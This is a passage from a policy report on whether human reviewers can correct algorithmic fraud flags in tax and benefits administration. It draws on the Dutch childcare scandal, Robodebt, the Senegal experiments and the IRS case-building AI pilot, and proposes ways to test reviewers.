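Officials who looked for a mistake in a parent's claim could often find one. A missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's share of the cost was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid. Amnesty International also found that reviewers could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If that parent had received more than €10,000 a year or had to repay more than €3,000, the authority recorded intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. The authority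 had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its own costs.

Many of these flags were correct in the narrow sense that the application contained an error. The serious mistake was to treat the error as fraud, and the rules left officials little room to correct that. The officials' findings may also have reinforced the model, which learned from applications that turned out to be incorrect. Intensive checks on one group would supply more such examples from that group. The government's analysis now recommends random samples, control groups, and regular feedback between the data specialists and the staff who handle the cases.

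The scandal that brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021 involved harsh legislation and obstructed appeals as well as the model. Officials had also used nationality outside the model. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) covered claims that the tax office had illegally collected data on dual nationals and used it in benefit investigations.

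A separate fraud register, FSV, affected income tax. According to Orbitax, a tax information service, FSV placed more than 270,000 taxpayers in a higher-risk group between 2012 and 2019. Close to 2,500 are due compensation because the authority had no justified tax reason for selecting their returns. The accounting firm PwC, which investigated the register for the Dutch government, documented that staff had used nationality and appearance to judge who was a fraud risk. Staff made these judgements themselves, and a reviewer who shares a score's bias is unlikely to correct it.

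### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt pursued people for supposed overpayments of benefits. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The scheme took the annual earnings figure that the tax office had from employers, divided it by the number of fortnights, and treated the average as what the person had actually earned in each one.

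Suppose a shop assistant earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The shop assistant correctly reports no earnings while out of work, receives A$500 each fortnight and owes nothing. But the software spreads the year's A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, giving average earnings of A$1,000, which would reduce the benefit to A$50. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and claims A$5,850.

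Averaging works for people with steady earnings but fails for casual and seasonal workers, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits.

Before the scheme, an official who saw a mismatch between the two sets of records could ask the employer for payslips. Officials handled roughly 20,000 cases a year this way. The online system introduced in 2016 sent up to 20,000 letters a week and made recipients responsible for explaining the mismatch, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the software could use the average instead and raise a debt without an official examining the evidence.

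It was reasonable to flag the mismatch. A person who told the benefits agency about much less than the A$26,000 their employer reported may well have left something out. Robodebt's error was billing people on the basis of the flag alone, without an investigation. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that income averaging alone could not support a debt, and in 2023 a royal commission concluded that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

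### How to tell whether review works

Review is useful only if officials drop wrong flags at a higher rate than right ones. In the earlier example, the invented tax authority flagged 57,500 returns, of which 8,000 were fraudulent. If its officials drop 40 percent of the flags at random, 4,800 fraudulent and 29,700 honest returns remain, and precision is still about 14 percent. If they instead drop 60 percent of the honest returns and only 10 percent of the fraudulent ones, 7,200 fraudulent and 19,800 honest returns remain, and precision rises to about 27 percent.

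The first group of officials overrides the system constantly, but its overrides are no better than chance. Comparing how often people follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong is more informative than counting overrides. That comparison requires knowing the truth about each case, which tax authorities usually don't.

### What Senegal's inspectors did with an algorithm's cases

The most direct evidence from tax comes from a field experiment in Senegal. Until 2017, inspectors there used their own discretion to choose which firms to examine. The tax administration then let a team of economists use a risk score to select about half of the firms to be examined at participating offices.

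Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) describe the score in *How to target enforcement at scale?*. Four of its indicators compared a firm's declarations with outside records, such as customs data and payments from state bodies. Six more compared the firm with similar firms, for instance to find unusually low profit margins. The team gave the outside records more weight because a low margin may only mean that business is bad. They chose a simple formula over machine learning because inspectors could understand it and the administration had few digital records of past examinations.

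Inspectors chose half of the on-site examinations, and the rest were chosen using the score. Desk examinations, which one inspector carries out from the office, also included a small group of firms chosen at random. EDI (2018), the research programme behind the project, counted 52 inspectors at seven tax centres in the first year. The 2019 programme covered 1,298 firms.

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that examinations selected by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47 percent less evasion than those chosen by inspectors. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The paper estimates that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

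The figure for evasion deserves some caution because it has changed a great deal. In the 2022 version, which used partial data, payments from the two methods were statistically equivalent. A 2024 abstract by Brockmeyer still described the amounts detected as similar, and another version of the 2025 paper by Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall at 89 percent. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, a World Bank review of the paper's code, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reproduced every exhibit in the paper's main section. The current figures therefore follow from the data and code, but this kind of check does not test the assumptions behind them. Every version found that inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's cases.

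It is unclear whether the inspectors skipped those cases because they recognised bad selections. Their spreadsheets marked the algorithm's cases as "New methods", so they could put less effort into them. The algorithm's firms were smaller on average, but the 2022 analysis found inspectors reluctant to open its cases at almost every firm size. They may have known things about these firms that were not in any database, or they may have preferred cases they had picked themselves. Nobody can tell how much evasion the unopened cases contained, which is the selective labels problem again.

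One result does favour the first explanation. In the 2022 analysis, the score was more likely than the inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with outside records, but less likely at firms without them. Such records existed for only about 28 percent of taxpayers. When they are missing, an inspector can still draw on knowledge that a formula can't use, such as that a restaurant is full every night.

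The team also gave inspectors extra information on some desk cases, such as the three main risks the score had identified. This made inspectors more likely to start an examination but did not significantly increase what they found. Explaining a flag can apparently make officials more willing to act on it without making them better at judging it.

Officials also choose some cases poorly. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, studied Italian tax returns and examinations of sole proprietors. They estimate that detected evasion would rise by as much as 38 percent if an algorithm's picks replaced the least promising tenth of the examinations officials had chosen. Unlike the Senegal experiment, this estimate relies on past data, so it does not account for how inspectors would treat cases selected by software.

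### Officials who knew less than the formula

A second experiment in Senegal, on property tax in Dakar, had the opposite result. The tax authority there has to estimate what each property would rent for. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods with more than 41,600 properties into two groups. In one, officials valued properties by their own judgement. In the other, a formula valued them using satellite images and features that officials recorded on site. The economists also tested a version of the formula that used no information from officials. As a benchmark, certified assessors valued 2,289 of the properties.

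Compared with officials' judgement, the formula with officials' input reduced the average gap between the official value and the assessors' value by 45 percent, while the formula without their input reduced it by 56 percent. The version with input did worse in the field because officials entered wrong property features, even though it had fitted the calibration data more closely.

Officials undervalued expensive properties in particular. Their valuations led to an effective tax rate of 3.8 percent for the cheapest fifth of properties and 1.7 percent for the most expensive fifth, while the tax code implied 4.4 and 8.6 percent. Officials made the same mistake when they valued properties from photographs, where they had nothing to gain, so corruption is unlikely to explain it. They also valued the property in the same photograph 31 percent lower if the researchers described the owner as retired,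 although retired people's properties in Dakar are not worth less. Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that the officials lacked knowledge, and that more training or experience would not have helped much.

The officials were less likely than the formula to overvalue the cheapest properties, and they came closer to the formula when they had met the owner. The economists therefore suggest leaving the cheapest fifth of properties to officials and using the formula alone for the rest.

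Differences in staff skill and available data help explain why the two Senegalese experiments had different results. The tax inspectors were highly skilled, while the property officials had less training than the assessors who set the benchmark. The property formula was also based on 4,916 professional valuations, but there was no reliable record of which firms had evaded tax to use for the examination score. Fraud detection usually lacks such a record, so the Dakar result is weak evidence for taking tax inspectors out of selection. It is better evidence that human input can make a system worse when the people who supply it don't know the answer.

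Officials may also have information that the designers never thought to collect. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) studied an agency that enforces environmental rules in Peru, where managers normally assign cases to analysts. Automated assignment reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points, because managers gave complex cases to experienced staff and the software did not.

### Following advice selectively

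Experiments suggest that people often follow advice when it matches what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. This differs from the usual worry, automation bias, in which reviewers trust the machine too much.

In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked participants to make decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance. In the first experiment, the prediction contradicted other evidence, and some participants were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. In the second, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether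 the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare-benefit scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may already have differed from the earlier participants. It is hard to know whether the scandal explains the result without a similar group tested before it.

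Dutch police officers behaved more like the participants in the second experiment. In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a realistic mock predictive policing system, officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explanations did not affect their trust. Officers like these will sometimes correct a bad recommendation because it looks wrong to them, but they will also reject good ones that look wrong.

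An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, comes closer to comparing responses to good and bad advice, though it concerned hiring and lending rather than tax. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had performed well.

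Around a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

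Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the two kinds of advice equally often, in 55 percent of cases. Because each choice was between two applicants, someone who ignored the advice would still agree with it roughly half the time. The figure therefore suggests indifference more than blind trust. EU Policy Lab (2024), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the project, also reported that overseers had largely ignored the advice.

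The advice still had some influence. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and German and Italian participants each tended to prefer people of their own nationality. A fair system with a biased reviewer can therefore still produce biased decisions. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

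However, the discriminatory AI was also more accurate. In the hiring task, it predicted performance correctly 91 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the fair version. Since participants earned money by picking good performers, some had a financial reason to accept its advice. Tax officials can face a similar conflict if their managers judge them by the revenue they collect, as the Dutch authority's need to recover its costs shows.

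Interviews with officials who use such tools also suggest that blind trust is unusual. Thea Snow found that front-line officials most often combined an algorithm's output with their own judgement. Some ignored it, and few deferred to it. But interviews cannot show whether the combined judgements were right, and officials may be reluctant to admit that they follow a score without thinking.

### Does a duty to review make bad systems look acceptable?

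In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, surveyed 41 such policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He claims that people generally cannot do what these policies ask of them, because they are poor at judging the quality of an algorithm's output and bring their own biases to it. If so, a rule requiring human review gives false reassurance. Governments can adopt a flawed system because a person will check it, then blame that person for missing its errors.

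The Dutch model fits this argument. The government could truthfully say that an official handled every selected application, and would have used this to argue that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply. But the officials could not see why the model had selected a family, and the rules they applied punished small errors severely.

Governments shouldn't remove the reviewers, because Robodebt shows what can happen when they do. Green doesn't propose removing them either. His proposal would place the burden of proof on the agency rather than on the official who reads the files. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm in the first place, and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works before relying on it. The public or its representatives would then be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the system.

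His first claim, that people cannot do the job, is more doubtful. The best evidence against it comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since 2016 a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later reconstructed the scores it should have shown.

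*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had moved closer to the tool's recommendations after the county introduced it, so they had not simply ignored it. Staff therefore did reasonably well on the test that matters, which is whether people follow wrong advice less often than right advice.

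That result is encouraging but covers only one kind of error. The fault produced scores that did not fit the family's circumstances, and staff could notice this from other information, including the call itself and the county's records. Errors would have been much harder to notice in a model that worked as designed but systematically overestimated the risk for one group, because its scores would have looked consistent with each other and with whatever assumptions the staff already held.

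### When reviewers can correct a system

Reviewers' access to independent evidence explains much of the difference between these cases. The staff in Allegheny County had the caller's account, and Senegal's inspectors often knew the firms or could look at their books. Dutch reviewers also had a file, but they could not use it to test the score because they did not know what the score was based on. A tax official reviewing the electrician from the first section would need the building firm's payment record and a chance to ask about it. A sentence explaining the score is much less useful, and the Senegal experiment suggests it may mainly encourage the official to proceed.

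Reviewers also need some relevant knowledge that the system lacks. Senegal's inspectors apparently had it where outside records were missing, and the property officials had it only for the cheapest homes. An authority can't infer this knowledge from a job title. It can test officials by giving them returns whose correct treatment it already knows, including some with false flags, and comparing how they handle the correct and false flags.

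Even a reviewer with knowledge and good evidence may have reasons not to use them. In the Netherlands, the tax authority needed to recover money, and the rules turned minor errors into large debts. The hiring and lending professionals put their companies' interests first. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff could depart from the score, even if they had to ask a supervisor. Ugale (2026) writes in *Bias in the Loop* that examiners in American anti-fraud work may rely too heavily on a risk score or drift towards familiar patterns of fraud. He sees these tendencies as predictable when people make decisions under pressure, and says agencies should plan for them when they design and test a system.

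However good these conditions are, reviewers cannot detect some errors by examining one case at a time. An official can see from the payslips that the Australian shop assistant owes nothing. But an official studying a single Dutch file could not tell how often the model selected people without Dutch nationality, and no single American tax examination would reveal the racial disparities that researchers found.

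## What makes the review of a flagged taxpayer effective?

The invented tax authority from the first section flagged 57,500 returns, of which 8,000 were fraudulent and 49,500 honest. An official who reviews a flag can clear it, which ends the matter, or uphold it, which sends the return on to a tax examination. Even if the officials did impressively well, upholding every fraudulent return and clearing 90 percent of the false flags, 4,950 honest taxpayers would still face an examination, and they would make up 38 percent of the upheld cases. If the officials cleared only 40 percent of the false flags, that share would rise to 79 percent. To get it down to 10 percent, they would have to clear about 98 percent of the false flags and still uphold every fraudulent return.

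At 10 minutes a flag, the queue takes about 9,600 hours, or the work of six or seven officials who each spend 1,500 hours a year on review. At 60 minutes, it takes 57,500 hours, or 38 officials. The authority could also give officials time to review each flag more carefully by using the stricter threshold from the first section. That threshold produced 15,900 flags, so the same 9,600 hours would allow 36 minutes for each, but the system would miss another 2,000 frauds.

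These review times are assumptions, because published measurements are scarce. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, assumes a median of six minutes per alert and notes that the figure has no public source.

### What the official needs, and how to test for it

Officials may have the power to override the system on paper but be unable to use it in daily work. Checking this requires following a sample of cleared flags, counting how many a supervisor reinstated, and comparing the effort of clearing a flag with the effort of upholding one. If upholding takes one click and clearing takes a form and a signature, tired officials will uphold. An approval step doesn't always prevent overrides, though, since child-welfare staff in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores even when an override needed a supervisor's consent.

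Reviewers rely more on the system when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, participants gave roughly equal weight to their first assessment and the AI's recommendation in their final estimates, and they relied more on the AI under time pressure. A tax authority can test the effect of time pressure by giving comparable officials the same files, with 10, 30 or 60 minutes for each, and seeing when accuracy stops improving. It should look at individual results as well as averages, because reviewers can work at very different speeds, as the three fraud analysts did in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022).

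Spending more time on each file also makes other taxpayers wait longer. TIGTA sampled identity-theft cases that the IRS closed in fiscal 2023 and found that they took 655 days on average, including 533 days waiting for an available employee, according to Biometric Update's *IRS weighs AI triage for identity theft backlog nearing 257,000 cases*.

The third condition is access to the original evidence, meaning the return, the other party's record and whatever the taxpayer sent in reply. A log can show which documents an official opened before deciding, but not whether the official read them. A better test is to give the official a file in which the one page that clears the taxpayer is deep in a long reply, and check whether the official finds it.

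Officials should also know why the system flagged the return and how often such flags are wrong. They can't learn either from a score of 87. If the flag concerns the electrician's missing $15,000, the official needs to look at the building firm's record; if it concerns vehicle costs, a mileage log is more useful. Before officials open a file, the authority can ask them what evidence would show that the flag was false and how many flags in a hundred they expect to be false. It can then compare their estimates with its records. At the invented authority, 86 flags in a hundred are false, so an official who guesses 20 will read every file with too much confidence in the flag.

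Training probably matters most when the machine is wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test in which nine readers assessed brain scans, some with false AI findings. For the scans with false findings, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. The sample is small, and experience isn't quite the same as training, but a tax authority could run the same comparison between its new and senior staff. Replacing experienced staff is also slow. According to Biometric Update, the IRS needs about 18 months to fully train an employee for complex identity-theft cases.

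The last condition is that performance targets must not penalize officials for overriding flags. If managers judge officials by how much tax they assess, time spent clearing an honest taxpayer looks wasted. A tester can recalculate one official's performance figures for a month as if ten of the flags they upheld had been correctly cleared, and check whether the figures get worse. A fall in clearances just before the end of each target period would also be suspicious.

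Agencies often measure success only by the fraud they stop, which leaves out reviews that clear honest people. In an example from benefits, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* in Civil Service World reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) said a fraud model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected.

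### Why an override rate proves little

A review team that made no mistakes would clear 86 percent of the invented authority's flags, because 86 percent are false. If 95 percent of flags were correct, the same team would clear 5 percent. The authority therefore can't interpret its override rate, the share of flags that reviewers clear, without some idea of the system's precision.

Even then it can mislead. Suppose one team upholds 90 percent of the frauds and 40 percent of the false flags, while a more cautious team upholds 60 percent of the frauds and 10 percent of the false flags. The first team clears 53 percent of the queue and the second 83 percent. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Its measure of the first is

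d′ = z(share of frauds upheld) − z(share of false flags upheld)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the first team this gives 1.28 − (−0.25), or 1.53. For the second it gives 0.25 − (−1.28), which is also 1.53. The teams are equally good at recognising fraud and differ only in how much suspicion they need before they uphold a flag. Officials who drop flags at random, like those in the previous section's example, have a d′ of zero however many they drop.

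Software can change how much evidence a reviewer needs before confirming a flag, without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI that recommends an answer with AI designed around weighing hypotheses. People performed equally well with both, but recommendations made them more willing to say yes, and only the people who received recommendations changed their threshold over time. A tax authority that measured only accuracy would have missed these differences.

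### Judging the file before seeing the score

One way to stop a score from swaying officials is to hide it until they have recorded an initial judgment. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested how a model's score affects three professional analysts of payment fraud. With only the transaction data, the analysts were right 62 percent of the time and took 59.5 seconds per case. When they could also see the score, they took 44.6 seconds and were right 51 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, since half the transactions were fraudulent. Explanations of the score brought accuracy back to between 57 and 60 percent, but that improvement could easily be due to chance.

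This is the closest evidence to tax work, but it is weak. It comes from three analysts, who saw only transactions the model was unsure about and always began with the stage without scores. If the scores had no effect, an accuracy gap this large would still appear about 8 times in 100.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran a larger comparison, in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image, and others only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who judged first took no longer overall. They agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their first view. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. In a queue where six flags out of seven are false, rejecting more bad advice seems worth missing some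 good advice, although a tax authority would have to confirm this on its own files.

Hiding the risk score may not be enough. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see in their worklist whether the AI had tagged an examination as normal. Some chose which software to use based on that tag, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan. A tax queue sorted by score reveals similar information, because the most suspicious file comes first. The tax authority would have to shuffle the files within each day's batch. After the official has first looked at a file, the authority would also have to reveal the reason for the flag so that the official can check the right evidence.

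### Mixing in unflagged returns and planted cases

Even after the queue is shuffled, officials know that every file in it was flagged. An authority can remove that clue by adding returns that the system did not flag. The DWP does this with a benefits model that screens requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. Reviewers receive a mix of high-risk and control-group requests, which DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes as a measure against human bias. They also do not see the risk score, according to *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, an article by the campaign group Foxglove.

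Mixing randomly chosen returns with flagged ones gives the authority a useful check on its reviewers. If officials find fault with 30 percent of flagged returns and 25 percent of randomly chosen ones, they are finding fault almost indiscriminately. Testing whether the mix makes reviewers more accurate would require a comparison group that saw only high-risk returns.

Suppose the invented authority gives its reviewers one unflagged return for every ten flagged ones. They would have 5,750 more files to review, each taking an hour. Only about 12 of those returns would be fraudulent, so the benefit lies almost entirely in what the authority learns about its reviewers. Officials should work from records the authority already holds and write to these taxpayers only if they find something, because writing to all of them would burden more than 5,700 honest people.

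Planted cases, the files with known answers from the previous section, test reviewers more directly, and the authority can calculate d′ from the results. The cases need to include both true and false flags, because an official who clears everyone would get a perfect score if all the flags were false. A pilot could use planted cases to run the tests of human use that Ugale calls for.

A precise measurement takes many planted flags. An official who clears 15 of 20 planted false flags has a measured rate of 75 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 90 percent. With 200 planted flags spread over a team, the uncertainty shrinks to roughly 6 percentage points either way. At an hour each, that takes only 200 of the 57,500 hours, so an authority can test a team regularly even if it can't rank individuals fairly.

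Convincing test files are hard to invent. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) created test cases for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* by removing a known fact from medical notes. When they tried to remove every trace of the fact, 44 percent of the attempts failed, mostly because it survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A tax authority would do better to reuse real returns from earlier years whose examinations have ended, with names and dates changed. Returns selected at random for examination are the best source, because flagged returns include none of the frauds the system misses.

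### Second readers and recorded reasons

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a way to combine human and AI judgments without letting one influence the other. A person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers calculated how this method would have performed on 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. On average, it was right 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

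The method did about 12 points worse than advice when the AI was wrong. This mattered little in the study's data, where the AI was right 77 percent of the time, but the tax system is wrong on 86 percent of the returns it flags. Because the system's vote on these returns is always "suspicious", a first official who wants to clear a flag disagrees with it and triggers a second reading.

The table shows what would happen at the invented authority if every official cleared 90 percent of false flags and upheld 90 percent of correct ones, and if two officials made their mistakes independently.

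| Arrangement | False flags upheld | Frauds upheld | Second readings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One official decides | 4,950 | 7,200 | 0 |
| A second official must agree before a flag is cleared | 9,405 | 7,920 | 45,350 |
| A second official must agree before a flag is upheld | 495 | 6,480 | 12,150 |

Tie-breaking (the middle row) catches 720 more frauds than a single official, but it nearly doubles the number of honest people examined and takes 45,350 more hours, at an hour per review. Checking only the upheld flags (the bottom row) takes about a quarter as many extra hours and removes nine-tenths of the remaining false flags, but it misses 720 frauds that a single official would catch. Both methods would have smaller effects in practice because officials' judgments are not fully independent, since a misleading file tends to mislead everyone who reads it. Checking only the upheld flags is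 probably the better way to decide whom to examine, though an authority that fears one very large fraud might reasonably prefer tie-breaking for its biggest cases.

Written reasons take less time, about 2,900 hours if officials spend three minutes on each of the 57,500 flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting the reasons for agreeing with a system as well as for disagreeing, and checking a sample of the agreements. If officials have to justify only their overrides, upholding a flag becomes the quick option. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers within the IRS, has similarly recommended that supervisors record whether they agree with an appeals officer's analysis of a case.

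Written reasons are more certain to help someone who later checks the decision than to improve the decision itself, because an official can write "consistent with risk indicators" on every file. The checker should ask whether the reason cites evidence that would look different if the taxpayer were honest.

### The IRS agent that builds a case

In November 2026 Jim Clifford, who directs return integrity and compliance services at the IRS, described a pilot that could change what an official reviews. According to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, existing models would still flag unusual returns and compare them with other data. An AI agent, software that carries out a series of steps on its own, would then organise the correspondence, read and summarise the pages the taxpayer sends, and "build a case". An employee would receive the case when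 it was ready for a decision. Clifford said people would still make the judgements, and gave no date for deployment.

Suppose the IRS suspects that the electrician left out the $15,000 on purpose. The electrician replies with 30 pages of bank statements and invoices. Page 22 is a letter in which the building firm admits that it recorded the payment under the wrong taxpayer's number. The agent's summary reads: "Taxpayer supplied bank statements and invoices, which do not show the payment." The summary is true but omits the letter, so even an employee with training, time and full power to override could read it and uphold the flag.

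Such a tool appeals to an agency that has lost many of its staff. If summaries cut a review from 60 minutes to 10, the invented authority would save almost 48,000 hours a year. The British Home Office measured a smaller saving when it tried AI summaries of asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run past 50 pages. Officials with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32 percent, according to *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Sampled decisions were of similar quality with and without the tool.

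That last result applies only to checked summaries, because specialists read every summary before the pilot used it and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or had missing information. The pilot therefore could not show what happens when officials receive faulty summaries. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so an official who doubted one had to search for the passage. The tool became operational in April 2026. When a member of parliament asked how the department would keep faulty summaries from caseworkers, the minister Alex Norris pointed to quality checks and a rule that officials must read all the evidence, in the Home Office's written answer *Asylum* (2026). The rule is sound, but following it may reduce the time the tool saves, since some of that saving presumably comes from reading less.

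Studies in other fields suggest that AI summaries omit information more often than they invent it. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 fabrications in 147 summaries of medical records. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that an omission in police work can weaken a strong case or strengthen a weak one.

Summaries seem especially likely to omit caveats. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had AI models judge a company's prospects from its financial documents and then from a summary about 4 percent as long. The summary changed the judgement for about 32 percent of quarterly filings and 25 percent of earnings calls. When the models reread the original instead, their judgement changed 6 to 7 percent of the time. Facts that qualified or explained the headline results made up 25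 percent of the content of the filings but only 9 percent of the summaries. People may react differently from models. But a taxpayer's reply to a fraud inquiry consists largely of such qualifying facts, because its purpose is to give the innocent cause of something that looks bad.

Using a second AI to check the summary is of limited help because it may miss omissions. Fox and colleagues gave AI checkers pairs of medical notes, one complete and one flawed. The checkers rated the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 percent when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50. Results improved when the software first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note, but the two versions of this method still caught only 25 and 37 percent of the notes with omissions. Physicians in a separate study found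 planted omissions about as often as other errors, so a person who has the original may still be the better check.

Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences doctors would include in a summary. Their tool then looks for important sentences missing from an AI-written summary. In 25 cases, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed as meaningful, at a cost of 3 to 13 cents each. A tax version would learn from examiners' old case notes. If those examiners habitually left out taxpayers' explanations, the tool would learn to treat them as unimportant.

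### What the IRS would have to keep

To find out later whether a summary misled an employee, the IRS would need the taxpayer's original pages, the summary exactly as the employee saw it, and the version of the tool that wrote it, including its instructions. It should also keep the other data the agent consulted and a log of what the employee opened before deciding. Without the tool version, nobody could tell whether page 22 went missing because of a one-off error or a fault that affected thousands of replies.

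The IRS has apparently not disclosed whether it will keep any of this. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, points out that the public account of the pilot also does not specify whether employees will get the original pages or only the summary, whether taxpayers will learn that software read their reply, or how anyone would detect omissions. It is also unclear whether the pilot has involved a real taxpayer's case.

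FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reports that the Treasury's public inventory from January 2026 described two AI agents at the IRS, one for computer infrastructure and one for routing scanned mail. Neither is the case-building pilot, which may have started later. But GAO found that the IRS's internal inventory had left out several AI tools contracted to help build criminal cases, so a tool's absence from a list is weak evidence that it does not exist.

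An appeal might not uncover the missing page either. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) reports that the IRS planned to use AI agents for tasks such as summarising cases in its Office of Appeals. If the appeals officer also starts from a summary, two people could decide the electrician's case without either seeing page 22.

Before expanding the pilot, the IRS could measure the danger of relying on the agent's summaries. It could give the same 200 closed cases to two groups of employees, one with the original pages and one with only the agent's summary, and count how often their decisions differ. Employees who read the same originals will sometimes disagree too, so a third group should also read the originals to show how much disagreement is normal. If each reading takes up to an hour, the three groups would need at most 600 hours in total.

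The IRS could also require employees to read the originals before deciding against a taxpayer, but let them clear a flag after reading only the summary. At the invented authority, if officials cleared 90 percent of the false flags from a 10-minute summary, they would spend another 50 minutes on each of the 12,950 remaining cases. The review would take about 20,400 hours in total, roughly a third of the time needed to read everything. Officials would have a good chance of catching an omission like the electrician's, because it would send the case to a full reading. The rule would not catch omissions that make a fraudster look honest, so the IRS would have to look for those by reading the originals in a random sample of cleared cases.

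## What does it mean to review the method as well as the case?

Hidden scores, planted cases and second readers make officials better at judging the returns a system flags, but do not help them find the 2,000 frauds that the hypothetical tax authority's system missed.

Reading one file at a time also hides patterns. Suppose 50,000 of the authority's 990,000 honest taxpayers got their tax number in the past two years, and they receive 10,000 of the 49,500 false flags. The system would then wrongly flag 20 percent of them, against about 4 percent of other honest taxpayers. Each of those 10,000 files may contain a plausible explanation for the flag, such as a new job or half a year of income. An official might notice that new tax numbers turn up often, but could not tell from the files that the people who hold them are only a twentieth of honest taxpayers.

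A mistake in choosing what the model should predict is even harder to notice. If a model has learned to predict something other than fraud or error, officials will see many false flags, but they would see many from a good system too. Dutch developers made this kind of mistake in 2014, which shows why someone has to examine the choices behind a model.

### The choices behind one Dutch model

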